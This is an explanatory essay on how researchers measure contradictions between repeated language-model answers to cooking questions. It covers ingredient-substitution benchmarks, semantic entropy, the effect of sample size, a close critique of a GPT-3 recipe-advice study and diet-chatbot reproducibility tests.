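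GISMo, a specialized program trained on the dataset, ranks possible substitutes. It combines the recipe's ingredient list with a network of 6,653 ingredients, which records how often they appear together in recipes and which flavor molecules they contain. GISMo's first choice matched a substitute from the comments in 20.6% of test cases. A much simpler method, which looks up the most frequent substitute in the training comments, did so in 18.1%.

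The gap between familiar and unfamiliar swaps was far larger. Fatemi and colleagues scored the rankings out of 100, giving full marks when a correct substitute came first, half marks when it came second, a third when it came third, and so on. GISMo averaged 46.5 on pairs of ingredients that had appeared in its training data with another recipe, and only 5.8 on new pairs. This suggests that it had mostly learned which swaps people talk about and much less about why they work. GISMo isn't a language model, but a language model trained on similar comments could easily have the same weakness.

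The format also can't represent changes that might save an almond flour cake, such as "almond flour and two more eggs" or "a quarter of the flour", because each entry replaces one ingredient with one other. The paper acknowledges this limit and warns that the recipes came mostly from American websites.

### What models know about ingredients

The remaining explanation is that the model has learned too little about the ingredients to make one answer more likely than the other. This is plausible for a model from 2022. The broadest evidence on newer models comes from *FLAVOURBENCH* (Chen and Hayretci, 2026), which tested 27 models available in August 2026.

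The test has 534 tasks, split equally among three types: finding substitutes, finding ingredients that go well with a given one, and finding ingredients that meet limits on diet and processing. In each task, the model chooses three of eight ingredients. The researchers scored all 56 possible choices before testing any model, so no person or other model has to judge the answers.

The scores come from Epicure, an ingredient embedding. An embedding represents each ingredient as a list of numbers, 300 of them in this case, so that software can measure how similar two ingredients are. For a substitution task, 80% of a choice's value is the similarity of the three ingredients to the original and 20% is how well they fit together. The researchers then convert the values within each task to a scale from 0 to 100:

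score = 100 × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The best of the 56 choices scores 100 and the worst scores 0. In one task, the models had to replace Boursin, a soft French cheese. Command R+, an older model that came last overall, picked fromage blanc, quail egg and goose egg, which scored 15.

Grok 4.6 had the highest average, 65.1, but its lead over the models just behind it was not statistically significant. On the substitution tasks, random choices would score 45.2. Command R+ scored 56.7, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 69.0, which is less than halfway from random guessing to perfect agreement with Epicure.

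Chen and Hayretci say that the scores measure agreement with Epicure, not with human taste, and nobody cooked the choices. The scores therefore don't show that these models know less than half of what there is to know about substitutes. Chen also helped to develop Epicure. When the researchers rescored the tasks with three other versions of Epicure, the best choice stayed the same in only 28% to 38% of tasks. The ranking of the models changed much less, so the test is better at comparing models than at showing that a particular answer is wrong. The researchers also set the models to do as little hidden reasoning as was practical, which may have lowered the scores.

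When tested on real substitutions from Recipe1MSubs, the three other versions of Epicure ranked the substitute that a commenter had named above roughly 80% of the alternatives in the same food group, on average, where chance would give 50%. This is a clear sign that Epicure captures something about how people cook. But because the test relies on comments, Epicure would score well for ranking a popular swap highly even if that swap ruins cakes.

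FlavourBench leaves two further gaps for the almond flour question. It tests which ingredients models pick as the best substitutes, but not whether they know if a swap would work in a particular recipe or how much to use. Its main analysis also has only one answer per model for each task, so it can't show whether a model would choose the same three ingredients again. A model that is wrong about an ingredient may be wrong in the same way every time, and its ignorance leads to contradictions only when it spreads its probability over several answers.

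### Adding the missing facts

One way to separate these causes is to add facts about the baker's plan to some versions of the prompt and facts about almond flour to others, sample many answers to each version at the same temperature, and see whether the division shrinks. If the answers differ only because the prompt leaves out the plan, details of the plan should make them agree. If they differ because the model lacks information about the flour, those details shouldn't help much, but an explanation of the flour should.

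| Sentence added to the cake question | Expected if the plan was unclear | Expected if the model lacked knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| I would replace a quarter of the flour. | Nearly all yes | Still divided |
| I would replace all the flour and change nothing else. | Nearly all no | Still divided |
| Almond flour has no gluten and very little starch. | Still divided | Mostly no |

The direction of the change matters as much as its size. If the answers became unanimous but were yes for both a quarter of the flour and all of it, the extra detail would have made the model more consistent without making it use the facts. The test also needs a fourth version, with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, as a control.

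Conflicting training texts could produce either pattern. A model that had learned when each piece of advice applies would respond to details of the plan. A model that had learned only "it works" and "it doesn't work" would in practice lack the knowledge to choose between them, and would behave that way.

Some evidence suggests that models don't always use the context they get. In the teff case, the model's verdict was the same with and without the recipe, even though the recipe gave a strong hint of the right answer.

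Senath, Athukorala and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Ingredient Substitution in Food Recipes*, tested the effect of added context on a larger scale. They asked two small models, now several generations old, for substitutes in 1,000 cases from Recipe1MSubs and varied how much of the recipe the prompt included. The figures show how often the model's suggestion matched the one from the comments:

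| Information in the prompt | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | Mistral (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to replace | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Ingredient and recipe title | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| Ingredient, title and full ingredient list | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Ingredient, title and cooking instructions | 6.5% | 6.8% |

The recipe title helped a little, presumably because it shows whether the dish is a cake or a stew. Adding the cooking instructions made the results worse than giving no context. Senath and colleagues suspect that irrelevant details in the longer prompts distracted the models. They counted matches with the comments, not contradictions between repeated answers, so their experiment can't show whether context makes a model less divided. Still, their results are a reason to add the one or two facts that determine the answer, such as how much flour the baker wants to replace, rather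 than everything about the recipe.

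## How contradictions across samples are counted

To find out whether an extra fact makes a model's answers contradict each other less, a researcher has to measure how much they contradict each other without it. Researchers usually fix the prompt and settings, draw a number of answers (n), split each one into separate claims, decide which claims conflict, and summarize the conflicts in a single figure. Choices at each step can change that figure a great deal, even when the answers stay the same.

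### Drawing the answers and splitting them into claims

All n answers must come from the same prompt, so each needs a new conversation without the earlier answers. The sampling settings must also stay the same. Haduong and colleagues drew their ten answers per question at temperature 0.7, without top-p truncation.

Most answers make several claims, so two answers can agree on one claim and conflict on another. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) treats a response as a series of assertions, each expressed with some degree of certainty. In its example, a reply states without hedging that Barack Obama is an American politician but hedges his year of birth with "I think" and "I'm not sure." Answer 2 about the almond flour also makes separate claims about the swap, the batter and the extract.

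Some answers don't address every topic. Of the four answers, only 2 and 4 give advice about the batter, so only one of the six possible pairs can conflict over it, and that pair does. A researcher could report this as one conflict in six pairs or one conflict in one pair, and has to state which pairs were counted.

Some answers make no relevant claim. A reader of a hummus recipe asked the blogger how many sesame seeds she would need to make her own tahini (sesame paste). Haduong and colleagues printed six of the model's answers. One only repeated that the recipe needs half a cup of tahini, and another said "I just buy it at the store". Neither conflicts with an answer that gives an amount, but counting them as agreement would make the model look more consistent than it was.

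### Four grades of difference

The differences between claims fall into four grades, and the answers that Haduong and colleagues printed contain an example of each:

| Grade of difference | One answer | Another answer | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite verdicts | Almond flour would work in the cake | Almond flour wouldn't work | Yes |
| Opposite claims about a property | Almond flour needs a drier batter, so add more of it | Almond flour needs a wetter batter, so add milk | Yes |
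| Incompatible quantities | The tahini takes 1½ cups of sesame seeds | The tahini takes ½ cup | Yes |
| Different but compatible suggestions | The bread dough may have needed more kneading | The yeast may not have been active enough | No |

Two quantities contradict each other only if they are for the same batch size and differ by more than a cook would care about, so a researcher has to choose a tolerance before counting. The answers about tahini ranged from 2 tablespoons of seeds to 1½ cups (24 tablespoons). Haduong and colleagues treat all of these as amounts for the half cup of paste in the recipe. But the lowest figure comes from an answer that calculated the amount of seeds from the oil the reader had mentioned ("2-4 oil"), so it may be for a smaller batch.

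A hedge can change how a difference is graded. In the bread example, one answer suggested that the dough might have needed more time to rise, and another that it might have risen too much and then collapsed. These would contradict each other as firm statements about the same loaf, but they are compatible as possibilities, since a baker who doesn't know what went wrong can reasonably consider both.

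Output instability includes such compatible diagnoses, so the 75% of prompts in which Haduong and colleagues found it is not a rate of contradictions.

### Deciding whether two answers conflict

The simplest test is whether the two texts are identical. It never misses a contradiction, because identical answers can't conflict, but it also flags answers that differ only in wording. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five models multiple-choice questions ten times each at temperature 0. On one task, which asked for the funniest edit of a band name or movie title, there was no question for which GPT-4o produced the same text in all ten runs, but it chose the same option in all ten runs for 95.2% of the questions.

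The researchers got that second figure using software that extracts the chosen option, so that "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as the same. They warn that many of its rules are specific to their setup. Such rules work badly on recipe advice. Only one of the four almond flour answers contains "yes", and none contains "no". A program that looked for "I don't think" would correctly mark answer 1 as a no, but it would wrongly do the same to answer 4, which recommends the swap and then says "I don't think it would make a big difference".

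A person who reads the answers avoids such mistakes, but people disagree. In Haduong and colleagues' study, the first author alone compared the ten answers to each prompt, so there is no second opinion to check against. In another part of the study, cooks and paid online workers judged whether single answers were correct, and agreement within each group was low (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was below 0.5). In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people independently labeled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. Neither task involved spotting contradictions, which may be easier, but the disagreement in both is a reason to use at least two coders and report how often they agree.

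Reading the answers in pairs also takes time, since ten answers to each of sixty prompts make 2,700 pairs. Researchers therefore often use a small model trained for natural language inference, which labels each pair as entailment (if the first is true, so is the second), contradiction, or neutral. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) used such a model, DeBERTa, to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. They checked it against 300 answers they had labeled by hand, and it was right for 92.7% of the answers to trivia questions and 95.5% of the answers to questions about a given passage.

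Contradictions are harder to identify in advice about batter than in trivia. Answers 2 and 4 conflict, but neither directly negates the other, so a reader has to know that flour thickens a batter and milk thins it to see the conflict. A model trained on sentence pairs could easily label them neutral, and so could a person who doesn't bake.

General-purpose language models contain more information about baking than entailment classifiers such as DeBERTa, and they can be given instructions about what to count as a contradiction. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers, and asked whether the first answer entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral. They preferred GPT-3.5 to DeBERTa because its labels agreed well with those of human raters.

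Such judges agree with people more often when the cases are clear. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) compared 13 models as judges on sentence pairs. It had labels from 100 people for each pair and used only pairs on which at least 80% of them agreed. The best judge, Gemma-4-31B-it, may therefore do worse on ambiguous pairs. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, the judge also matched people best where they agreed with one another. On unanimous cases, it scored 0.93 with a two-way choice but only 0.63 with a rating scale, so it may be better to ask a judge whether two claims conflict than how much they conflict. Because the judge is itself a language model, its label for a borderline pair may also change from run to run.

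Hedged answers are the hardest for every method to count. The usual rule is to ignore the hedge and compare the claims, so "I think it would be fine" counts as a yes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) treats "1961", "August 4, 1961", and a tentative "I think" followed by 1961 as agreeing about when someone was born. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same idea when it defines a model's confidence in a claim as the share of sampled answers that don't contradict it.

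A hedged reply can be counted as a yes or no only if it still favors one answer. A reply such as "it might hold together, or it might crumble" favors neither. For factual questions, the judge in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) had a rule that an answer of the form "maybe X or Y" is incorrect unless every candidate is right. The judge agreed with a human on 98% to 100% of the answers checked, depending on the type of question. A count of contradictions needs a similar rule, such as a separate "undecided" label that conflicts with neither yes nor no.

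People and models may not use an "unknown" label in the same way. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gave models and human annotators the option of answering "Unknown/Hard to Say" to questions about court opinions. Most models' disagreements with the humans mainly involved that option rather than opposite answers. Models also chose it more often on questions that divided the humans.

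### Measures of disagreement

Once every answer has a verdict, a researcher can summarize the split in several ways. In the formulas below, n is the number of answers to one prompt and nₖ is the number with verdict k.

The modal share is the proportion of answers that give the most common verdict, known as the modal answer:

modal share = (largest nₖ) / n

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses this share to estimate the probability of a model's most likely answer, added up over all the ways of reaching it. The estimate approaches the true value as n grows.

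Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two different answers from the sample have different verdicts:

pairwise disagreement = 1 − Σₖ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The any-contradiction rate covers a whole set of prompts and ignores how lopsided each split is:

any-contradiction rate = (prompts with at least one conflicting pair among n answers) / (all prompts)

For example, GPT-4o gave the same option in all ten runs for 95.2% of the questions about edited names, so its any-contradiction rate on those questions was 4.8% at n = 10.

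Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the verdicts:

entropy = −Σₖ (nₖ/n) log₂(nₖ/n)

It is zero when all the answers agree. For two verdicts it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at an even split, and it can go higher when there are more. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is 0.69 nats.)

The four printed almond flour answers consist of three yeses and one no. The modal share is 3/4, or 0.75. The no conflicts with each of the three yeses, so 3 of the 6 pairs disagree, which is 0.50. The entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or 0.81 bits. (Squaring the shares, as in 1 − 0.75² − 0.25², would put the pairwise disagreement at 0.375, because that calculation also pairs each answer with itself.)

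These figures describe four answers picked for print, so they can't estimate a rate. If Haduong and colleagues took those four from their ten, the full set could have been anything from nine yeses and one no to three yeses and seven noes:

| Answers | Modal share | Pairwise disagreement | Any contradiction? | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 yes, 1 no (as printed) | 0.75 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.81 bits |
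| 9 yes, 1 no | 0.90 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.47 bits |
| 3 yes, 7 no | 0.70 | 0.47 | Yes | 0.88 bits |

In the last row, even the modal answer is different. Drawing four answers at random would be fairer, but four is still far too few. With three yeses out of four, a 95% confidence interval for the true probability of a yes runs from about 19% to 99%.

How a coder treats a single hedge can matter as much as the choice of measure. A strict coder might mark answer 2 as undecided because of its opening disclaimer, leaving two yeses and one no. If the undecided answer stayed in the count but conflicted with no other answer, pairwise disagreement would fall to 2 of 6 pairs, or 0.33. If the coder dropped it, disagreement would rise to 2 of 3 pairs, or 0.67.

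### Semantic entropy

Calculating entropy requires categories, and free text has no predefined ones. Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy, a method that creates them automatically. Researchers mostly use it to detect likely errors.

The method starts by sampling several answers to one prompt. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at temperature 0.5, because a lower temperature produced too little variety and a higher one too many bad answers. Farquhar and colleagues, who refined the method, used ten answers at temperature 1 and found that such details made little difference. Both groups were trying to predict wrong answers, whereas a study of what users receive should sample at the same temperature as the service.

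Next, software groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are equivalent answers to a question about France's capital, although "Paris" alone states nothing. The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

The software then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy of the totals. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with invented answers about the French capital:

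| Possible answers | Probabilities | Ordinary entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, Rome, London | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.94 nats | 0.94 nats |
| Paris, It's Paris, London | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.94 nats | 0.33 nats |

Ordinary entropy is the same in both rows because it counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outcomes. Semantic entropy combines them into one meaning with a probability of 0.9.

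The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Farquhar and colleagues compensate by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, then rescale the group totals so that they add up to 1. They acknowledge that this averaging has little theoretical justification. When a service doesn't provide token probabilities, they use the share of answers in each group instead, which gives the entropy formula above. This discrete version performed about as well in their tests.

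Two answers can fail the mutual entailment test without contradicting each other. Asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the method grouped them separately and wrongly classified the model as uncertain. It would do the same with compatible explanations for a failed loaf. Semantic entropy therefore measures differences in meaning, and a researcher who wants to count only contradictions has to look for the "contradiction" label.

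For the same reason, the method can give strange results on long answers. No two of the four cake answers entail each other, because each gives different advice about the extract. Grouping by whole answer would put each one in its own group, for an entropy of 2 bits, the highest possible for four answers. Grouping by verdict alone gives 0.81 bits.

Farquhar and colleagues deal with this by splitting long texts automatically. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. For the cake, this method would turn the advice about milk into a question such as "Does the batter need more liquid with almond flour?", so every new answer would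 address the same point.

#### Later refinements

Some later work groups answers differently. The original shortcut compares a new answer with only one member of each group, which assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. This assumption can fail when judgments are approximate. For example, 1 cup of sesame seeds is close to ¾ cup, and ¾ cup is close to ½ cup, but 1 cup is twice ½ cup. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) uses a language model to judge similarity and groups all answers connected by a chain of matches. The result no longer depends on the order of the answers, but all three quantities would end up in one group.

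*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) grouped individual claims by mutual entailment, much as Farquhar and colleagues did, and measured the grouping errors. In an automated check, about 14% of the claims left out of a group should have been in it. These missed matches make a model's answers look more inconsistent than they are.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by the similarity of their embeddings instead of testing for entailment, so it doesn't have to run an entailment model on every pair. Each embedding covers both the question and the answer. A researcher studying recipe advice should check that the method separates "almond flour would work" from "almond flour wouldn't work", since the two answers have the same subject and nearly all the same words.

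Another problem is that ten answers can miss rare meanings altogether, which makes the entropy too low on average. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a solution from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they haven't yet seen from the number they have seen only once:

estimated number of meanings = kn / (n − f₁)

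Here k is the number of different meanings in the sample and f₁ is the number that occur exactly once. Suppose ten answers about a failed loaf give five different main diagnoses, three of them only once. The estimate is 5 × 10 / (10 − 3), or about seven, so roughly two diagnoses are probably missing from the sample. The correction is not useful for a yes-or-no verdict, which has only two possible values.

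McCabe and colleagues compared this estimate with another based on how strongly the answers entail one another, and used the larger one to correct the entropy. For all five models and all four sets of questions they tested, the corrected entropy from ten answers was closer on average to the entropy from 100 answers than the uncorrected entropy was. On biomedical questions, many of which have several correct answers, the correction cut the average squared error by more than half. The entropy from 100 answers is also an estimate, and *SENECA* (2026), which offers a different correction for small samples, notes that no formula for estimating entropy is unbiased in every case.

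Other researchers change how they sample answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) keeps drawing answers until its estimate is precise enough, so it can draw fewer when they all agree. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) looks for answers with different meanings. This finds alternatives sooner, but simply counting these answers would overstate how often users see the rare ones.

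### The effect of the number of samples

The any-contradiction rate depends heavily on n. Suppose a model says yes with probability p and no otherwise, and each answer is an independent draw. The chance that all n answers are yes is pⁿ, and the chance that all are no is (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case there is at least one contradiction, so its probability is:

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the less common verdict has a probability of 0.1, the chance that two answers contradict each other is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01, or 18%. The chance that ten answers include both verdicts is 65%. The model's probability of giving each verdict is the same in both cases, but a larger sample is more likely to include the less common one.

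| Probability of the less common verdict | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 94% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

As more answers are sampled per prompt, the contradiction rate approaches 100% for any prompt on which both verdicts are possible. A high rate from a large sample can therefore mean only that the model is rarely certain, while a low rate from two answers can miss many prompts on which one verdict is much more common than the other.

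Readers can't directly compare a contradiction rate from two answers per prompt with one from ten, or convert one into the other without more information. A rate of 65% with ten answers per prompt would result if each answer had a 10% chance of giving the rarer verdict for its prompt, or if the model was evenly split on 65% of the prompts and certain about the rest. With two answers per prompt, the rate would be 18% in the first case and about 33% in the second.

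The number of samples also affects some of the other measures. For an evenly split model, the true modal share is 0.50, but the average is 0.75 in samples of two and 0.62 in samples of ten, because one verdict usually gets ahead by chance. The average entropy in samples of two is 0.5 bits instead of the true 1 bit. Average pairwise disagreement is the same for every n, although larger samples make the estimate more precise. It also equals the any-contradiction rate at n = 2, which makes it the best of these measures for comparing studies.

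A rule that tolerates some disagreement gives another result. If each answer has a 0.1 chance of giving the rarer verdict, a prompt would pass the nine-out-of-ten test used by Pinhanez and colleagues 74% of the time and produce a contradiction 65% of the time. The figures add up to more than 100% because a nine-to-one split counts as consistent under their rule but as contradictory under the rule that counts any disagreement.

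Readers can interpret a contradiction rate only if researchers publish the exact prompts, the model version, the dates, the temperature and any truncation, the number of prompts, and the number of answers to each. Researchers should also state which grades of difference they counted, what tolerance they allowed for quantities, and how they treated hedges and non-answers. They should say which people or software compared the answers and how often a second coder agreed on a sample. They should also give the formula, including the base of the logarithm if it is an entropy.

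The most useful addition is the count of each verdict for every prompt, because readers can use it to calculate any of these measures and work out what a smaller sample would have shown. If a prompt gets nine yeses and one no, two answers picked at random would contradict each other 20% of the time, because 9 of the 45 pairs conflict. Haduong and colleagues give the model, settings, dates and sample sizes, but their percentage combines contradictions with harmless differences, which readers can't separate without the individual answers.

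## What repeated food questions have shown

The study behind the almond flour answers tested GPT-3 in two ways. People who read one answer per question were mostly satisfied. But when the first author compared ten answers to each question, only eight of the sixty sets were free of problems. These results can both be true because the most common problem in the second test is visible only when answers are compared.

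### Ratings of single answers

Haduong and colleagues took their questions from a collection of about 105,000 recipes on 192 blogs. A program searched the readers' comments for words such as "instead", "why" and "can I", and treated the first reply to each matching comment as the reference answer. In the printed examples, that reply usually seems to come from the blogger. The researchers used sixty questions, each from a different blog. The most common type was about substituting an ingredient, followed by requests to clarify an ingredient or an instruction.

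Eight crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and three people from culinary training programs rated the answers. Two of the three worked as professional chefs, and the third was still in training. Each rater judged thirty of GPT-3's answers and thirty human ones, in random order and without labels. They read the recipe, the question and the answer but did not cook anything.

This is how often each group gave an answer the highest rating for satisfaction, 5 out of 5:

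| Raters | GPT-3's answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| Culinary experts | 53.8% | 40.0% |

Both groups also marked GPT-3's answers correct more often than the human answers. But GPT-3's lead in satisfaction was not statistically significant, and the experts gave few ratings of its answers, at most 90, because two of them judged one half and the third judged the other half alone. The satisfaction percentages may also leave out wrong answers, because the satisfaction scale in the printed questionnaire appears only after a rater marks an answer correct.

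Of the answers with the highest rating, 79% contained some hedging, a slightly higher share than among the rest. The researchers had expected raters to dislike hedged answers. They suggest that people accept hedging because they know that cooking isn't an exact science.

The raters' low agreement about which answers were correct, with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 in both groups, is easier to interpret from the formula:

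alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha below 0.5 means that the raters disagreed more than half as often as they would have if someone had shuffled their ratings at random. Alpha can be this low even when raters agree on most answers, if nearly all the ratings are the same. Suppose two people judge 100 answers, each marks 90 correct, and they disagree about 12. They agree on 88%, but chance alone would produce only about 18 disagreements, so alpha is roughly 1 − 12/18, or about a third. The raters in the study could therefore have agreed on most answers and still been a poor guide to which ones were wrong.

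One disagreement between raters was about food safety. A reader of a recipe for marinated chicken thighs asked whether basting with the leftover marinade could cause contamination. The answer was to pour all the marinade into the baking dish and baste with the hot pan juices. One rater marked this correct and gave it 4 out of 5, but wanted an explanation of why it was safe. Another marked it wrong for describing an incorrect or unsafe process. The recipe calls for baking the chicken in all the marinade and basting it after 15 to 20 minutes, so the second rater apparently rejected an answer that followed the recipe.

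### Comparing ten answers

For the second test, the researchers generated ten answers to each of the same sixty questions with the same settings. The first author then compared the answers within each set and listed the problems. The published table gives percentages, to which the last column adds the number of prompts:

| Problem in at least one of the ten answers | Share of prompts | Number of prompts |
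|---|---|---|
| Output instability | 75.0% | 45 |
| Unsuitable language style, such as vague wording where a cook needs precision | 43.3% | 26 |
| Hallucination, including answers that ignore the recipe | 18.3% | 11 |
| Errors from an existing checklist for machine-written text, such as self-contradiction | 16.7% | 10 |
| Agreement with a mistaken suggestion in the question | 5.0% | 3 |
| Recommendation of a particular brand or web page | 1.7% | 1 |
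| Failure to answer the question | 1.0% | Not a whole number |
| None of these | 13.3% | 8 |

The 1.0% can't be a share of sixty prompts, because one prompt is 1.7%. It may be a misprint for 1.7%, or a share of all 600 answers, which would be six answers. Haduong's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions*, includes the study and has the same figure.

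The table looks much worse than the ratings partly because it counts prompts rather than answers. A prompt counts as having a hallucination if at least one of its ten answers does. The 11 prompts with hallucinations could therefore contain as few as 11 bad answers out of 600, or 1.8%, or as many as 110, or 18.3%. At the low end, someone who reads one answer to each of the sixty questions would see about one hallucination on average.

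Output instability is a difference between answers to the same prompt, so a rater who saw only answer 2 about the almond flour could judge whether it was right, but not whether the model would repeat it. Fifty-two prompts had a problem of some kind and only 45 were unstable, so at least seven were stable but had some other problem.

The second most common problem, unsuitable style, is more debatable. It includes hedges such as saying that a substitution "should" work, and the raters gave many hedged answers the highest marks. The experts did complain about hedging more often in GPT-3's answers than in the human ones, so the criticism may be justified. But a cook might reasonably prefer "should work" to a firm yes from a model whose answer to the same question is sometimes no.

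### Sesame seeds and stalled bread

The answers about tahini have several of these problems. Four of the six printed answers give an amount of sesame seeds, and the largest, 1½ cups, is twelve times the smallest. The answer printed above them, apparently the reference answer, is about 1 cup.

The reader had mentioned "2-4 oil" without a unit, and two of the model's answers gave this as 2 to 4 tablespoons, as if that were part of an established recipe. Two gave links to tahini recipes that don't exist. The answer that calculated the amount of seeds from the amount of oil also made a mistake. It gave the usual ratio of seeds to oil as 1:1 or 2:1 and recommended 2 to 4 tablespoons of seeds, but at 2:1 the same oil would need 4 to 8 tablespoons.

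A cook could discover the dead links by clicking on them, and a careful one might notice the mistake in the ratio. But the cook would need a second answer or another source to learn that the amount was in doubt. A wrong amount does little harm here. Haduong and colleagues point out that someone with too little paste can grind more seeds, and someone with too much can keep the rest. A wrong answer to the almond flour question can't be corrected this way, because a cook can't add structure to a cake that has already collapsed.

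The bread answers are harder to classify. A reader's two loaves had "stalled", and the reader wondered whether the cause was a second rise of an hour instead of thirty minutes. The reply on the blog suggested the yeast or the temperature of the house. The researchers printed four of the model's answers:

| Answer | Possible causes | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The dough needed longer to rise, or was too cold for the yeast | Let it rise in a warm place |
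| 2 | The dough didn't rise enough the second time, or needed more kneading | None |
| 3 | The dough wasn't warm enough, or the yeast wasn't active enough | Test the yeast in warm water with sugar |
| 4 | The dough rose too much and collapsed in the oven, or needed longer baking | Bake it a few minutes longer |

All of these could be reasonable guesses about a loaf that nobody else has seen, and the baker could follow all the advice at once. But the answers disagree about the longer rise, which the baker had asked about. Answer 4 implies that an hour may have been too long, while answers 1 and 2 imply that it may have been too short. Depending on which answer they got, one baker might cut the next rise back to thirty minutes and another might extend it to ninety.

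### How much the 75% can support

Of the sixty prompts, 45 were unstable, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84% for the share of unstable prompts (using Wilson's method). The sample is therefore large enough to show that instability was common, at least as the first author defined it. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled. It is valid only if the sixty are typical of cooking questions and the first author classified every set correctly.

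No one else classified the sets, so the second assumption is hard to check. Haduong and colleagues also counted compatible answers as unstable if they named different substitutes or causes. A question such as "What can I use instead of mushrooms?" has many good answers, and a model that gave the same one ten times would arguably be less useful.

The printed examples show clear contradictions for only two prompts, about the cake and the tahini, so the share of prompts with real contradictions could be anywhere from 3% to 75%. It is probably well above 3%, since the authors chose a few examples to illustrate a common problem, but the published figures don't allow a better estimate.

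A person who asked a question twice would see a contradiction much less than 75% of the time, even if all 45 prompts had produced opposite verdicts. If every question had two possible verdicts and the model gave the less common one with a probability of 0.13, ten answers would include both verdicts for about 75% of the questions, the same share the study found. Two answers would conflict for only about 23%.

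Haduong and colleagues don't report the splits, so the real ones may have been more or less even than that. If each of the 45 sets had nine answers on one side and one on the other, two answers picked at random from a set would conflict 20% of the time, or 15% over all sixty prompts. If each set had split five to five, they would conflict 56% of the time, or 42% over all sixty. A cook who asked twice would usually get the same answer in the first case, but in the second the chance of a match would be little better than a coin toss.

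Haduong and colleagues say they accessed text-davinci-003 from August to November 2022, but OpenAI didn't release that model until the last days of November. Haduong repeats the same name and dates in the dissertation. An earlier model may have written some of the answers, or the dates may include preliminary work, with the final runs done in a few days at the end. If one model wrote the rated answers and another wrote the sets of ten, the change of model could explain some of the contrast between the two tests, although the researchers describe the setup as the same. Nobody outside OpenAI can now rerun the prompts to check, because the company shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024.

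### Repeated questions about diet

No one appears to have published a test that asks a 2025 or 2026 model the same cooking questions ten times each. The closest evidence comes from nutrition researchers, who have asked chatbots the same diet questions three times. Three answers are enough to reveal a model whose answers change constantly, but they miss most rare contradictions. If a model gives the less common verdict 10% of the time, three answers will include both verdicts only 27% of the time, compared with 65% for ten answers.

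#### Ten chatbots over three days

An early study, *Comparison of the Accuracy, Completeness, Reproducibility, and Consistency of Different AI Chatbots* (Ponzo, Rosato and colleagues, 2024), tested ten chatbots on three consecutive days in June 2024. Most of those models are now obsolete. The researchers asked for a diet plan for each of two invented patients: a 35-year-old man with obesity and no other illness, and a 65-year-old woman with obesity, type 2 diabetes, signs of kidney disease and reduced muscle mass.

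Three dietitians scored how well the answers matched on each topic. They gave 2 points if the answers from all three days agreed, 1 point if two agreed and none if all three differed, and the researchers converted the average to a percentage. For the man's plan, scores ranged from 50% for ChatGPT 4.0 to 86.1% for the chatbot Chatsonic. A chatbot would score 50% if two of its three answers agreed on every topic, or if all three agreed on half the topics and none agreed on the rest, so the score doesn't mean that half the answers were contradictory.

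Google's Gemini had the highest reproducibility score for the woman's plan, 94.4%, although it never provided a plan. In the first case, it had explained that it wasn't a dietitian. Refusing may have been sensible with such a complicated patient, but the result shows that a chatbot can score high on reproducibility by consistently not answering. Chatsonic's reproducibility score for the man's plan was also high, but its accuracy was only 31.1%, compared with 67.2% for ChatGPT 3.5, which was among the least reproducible.

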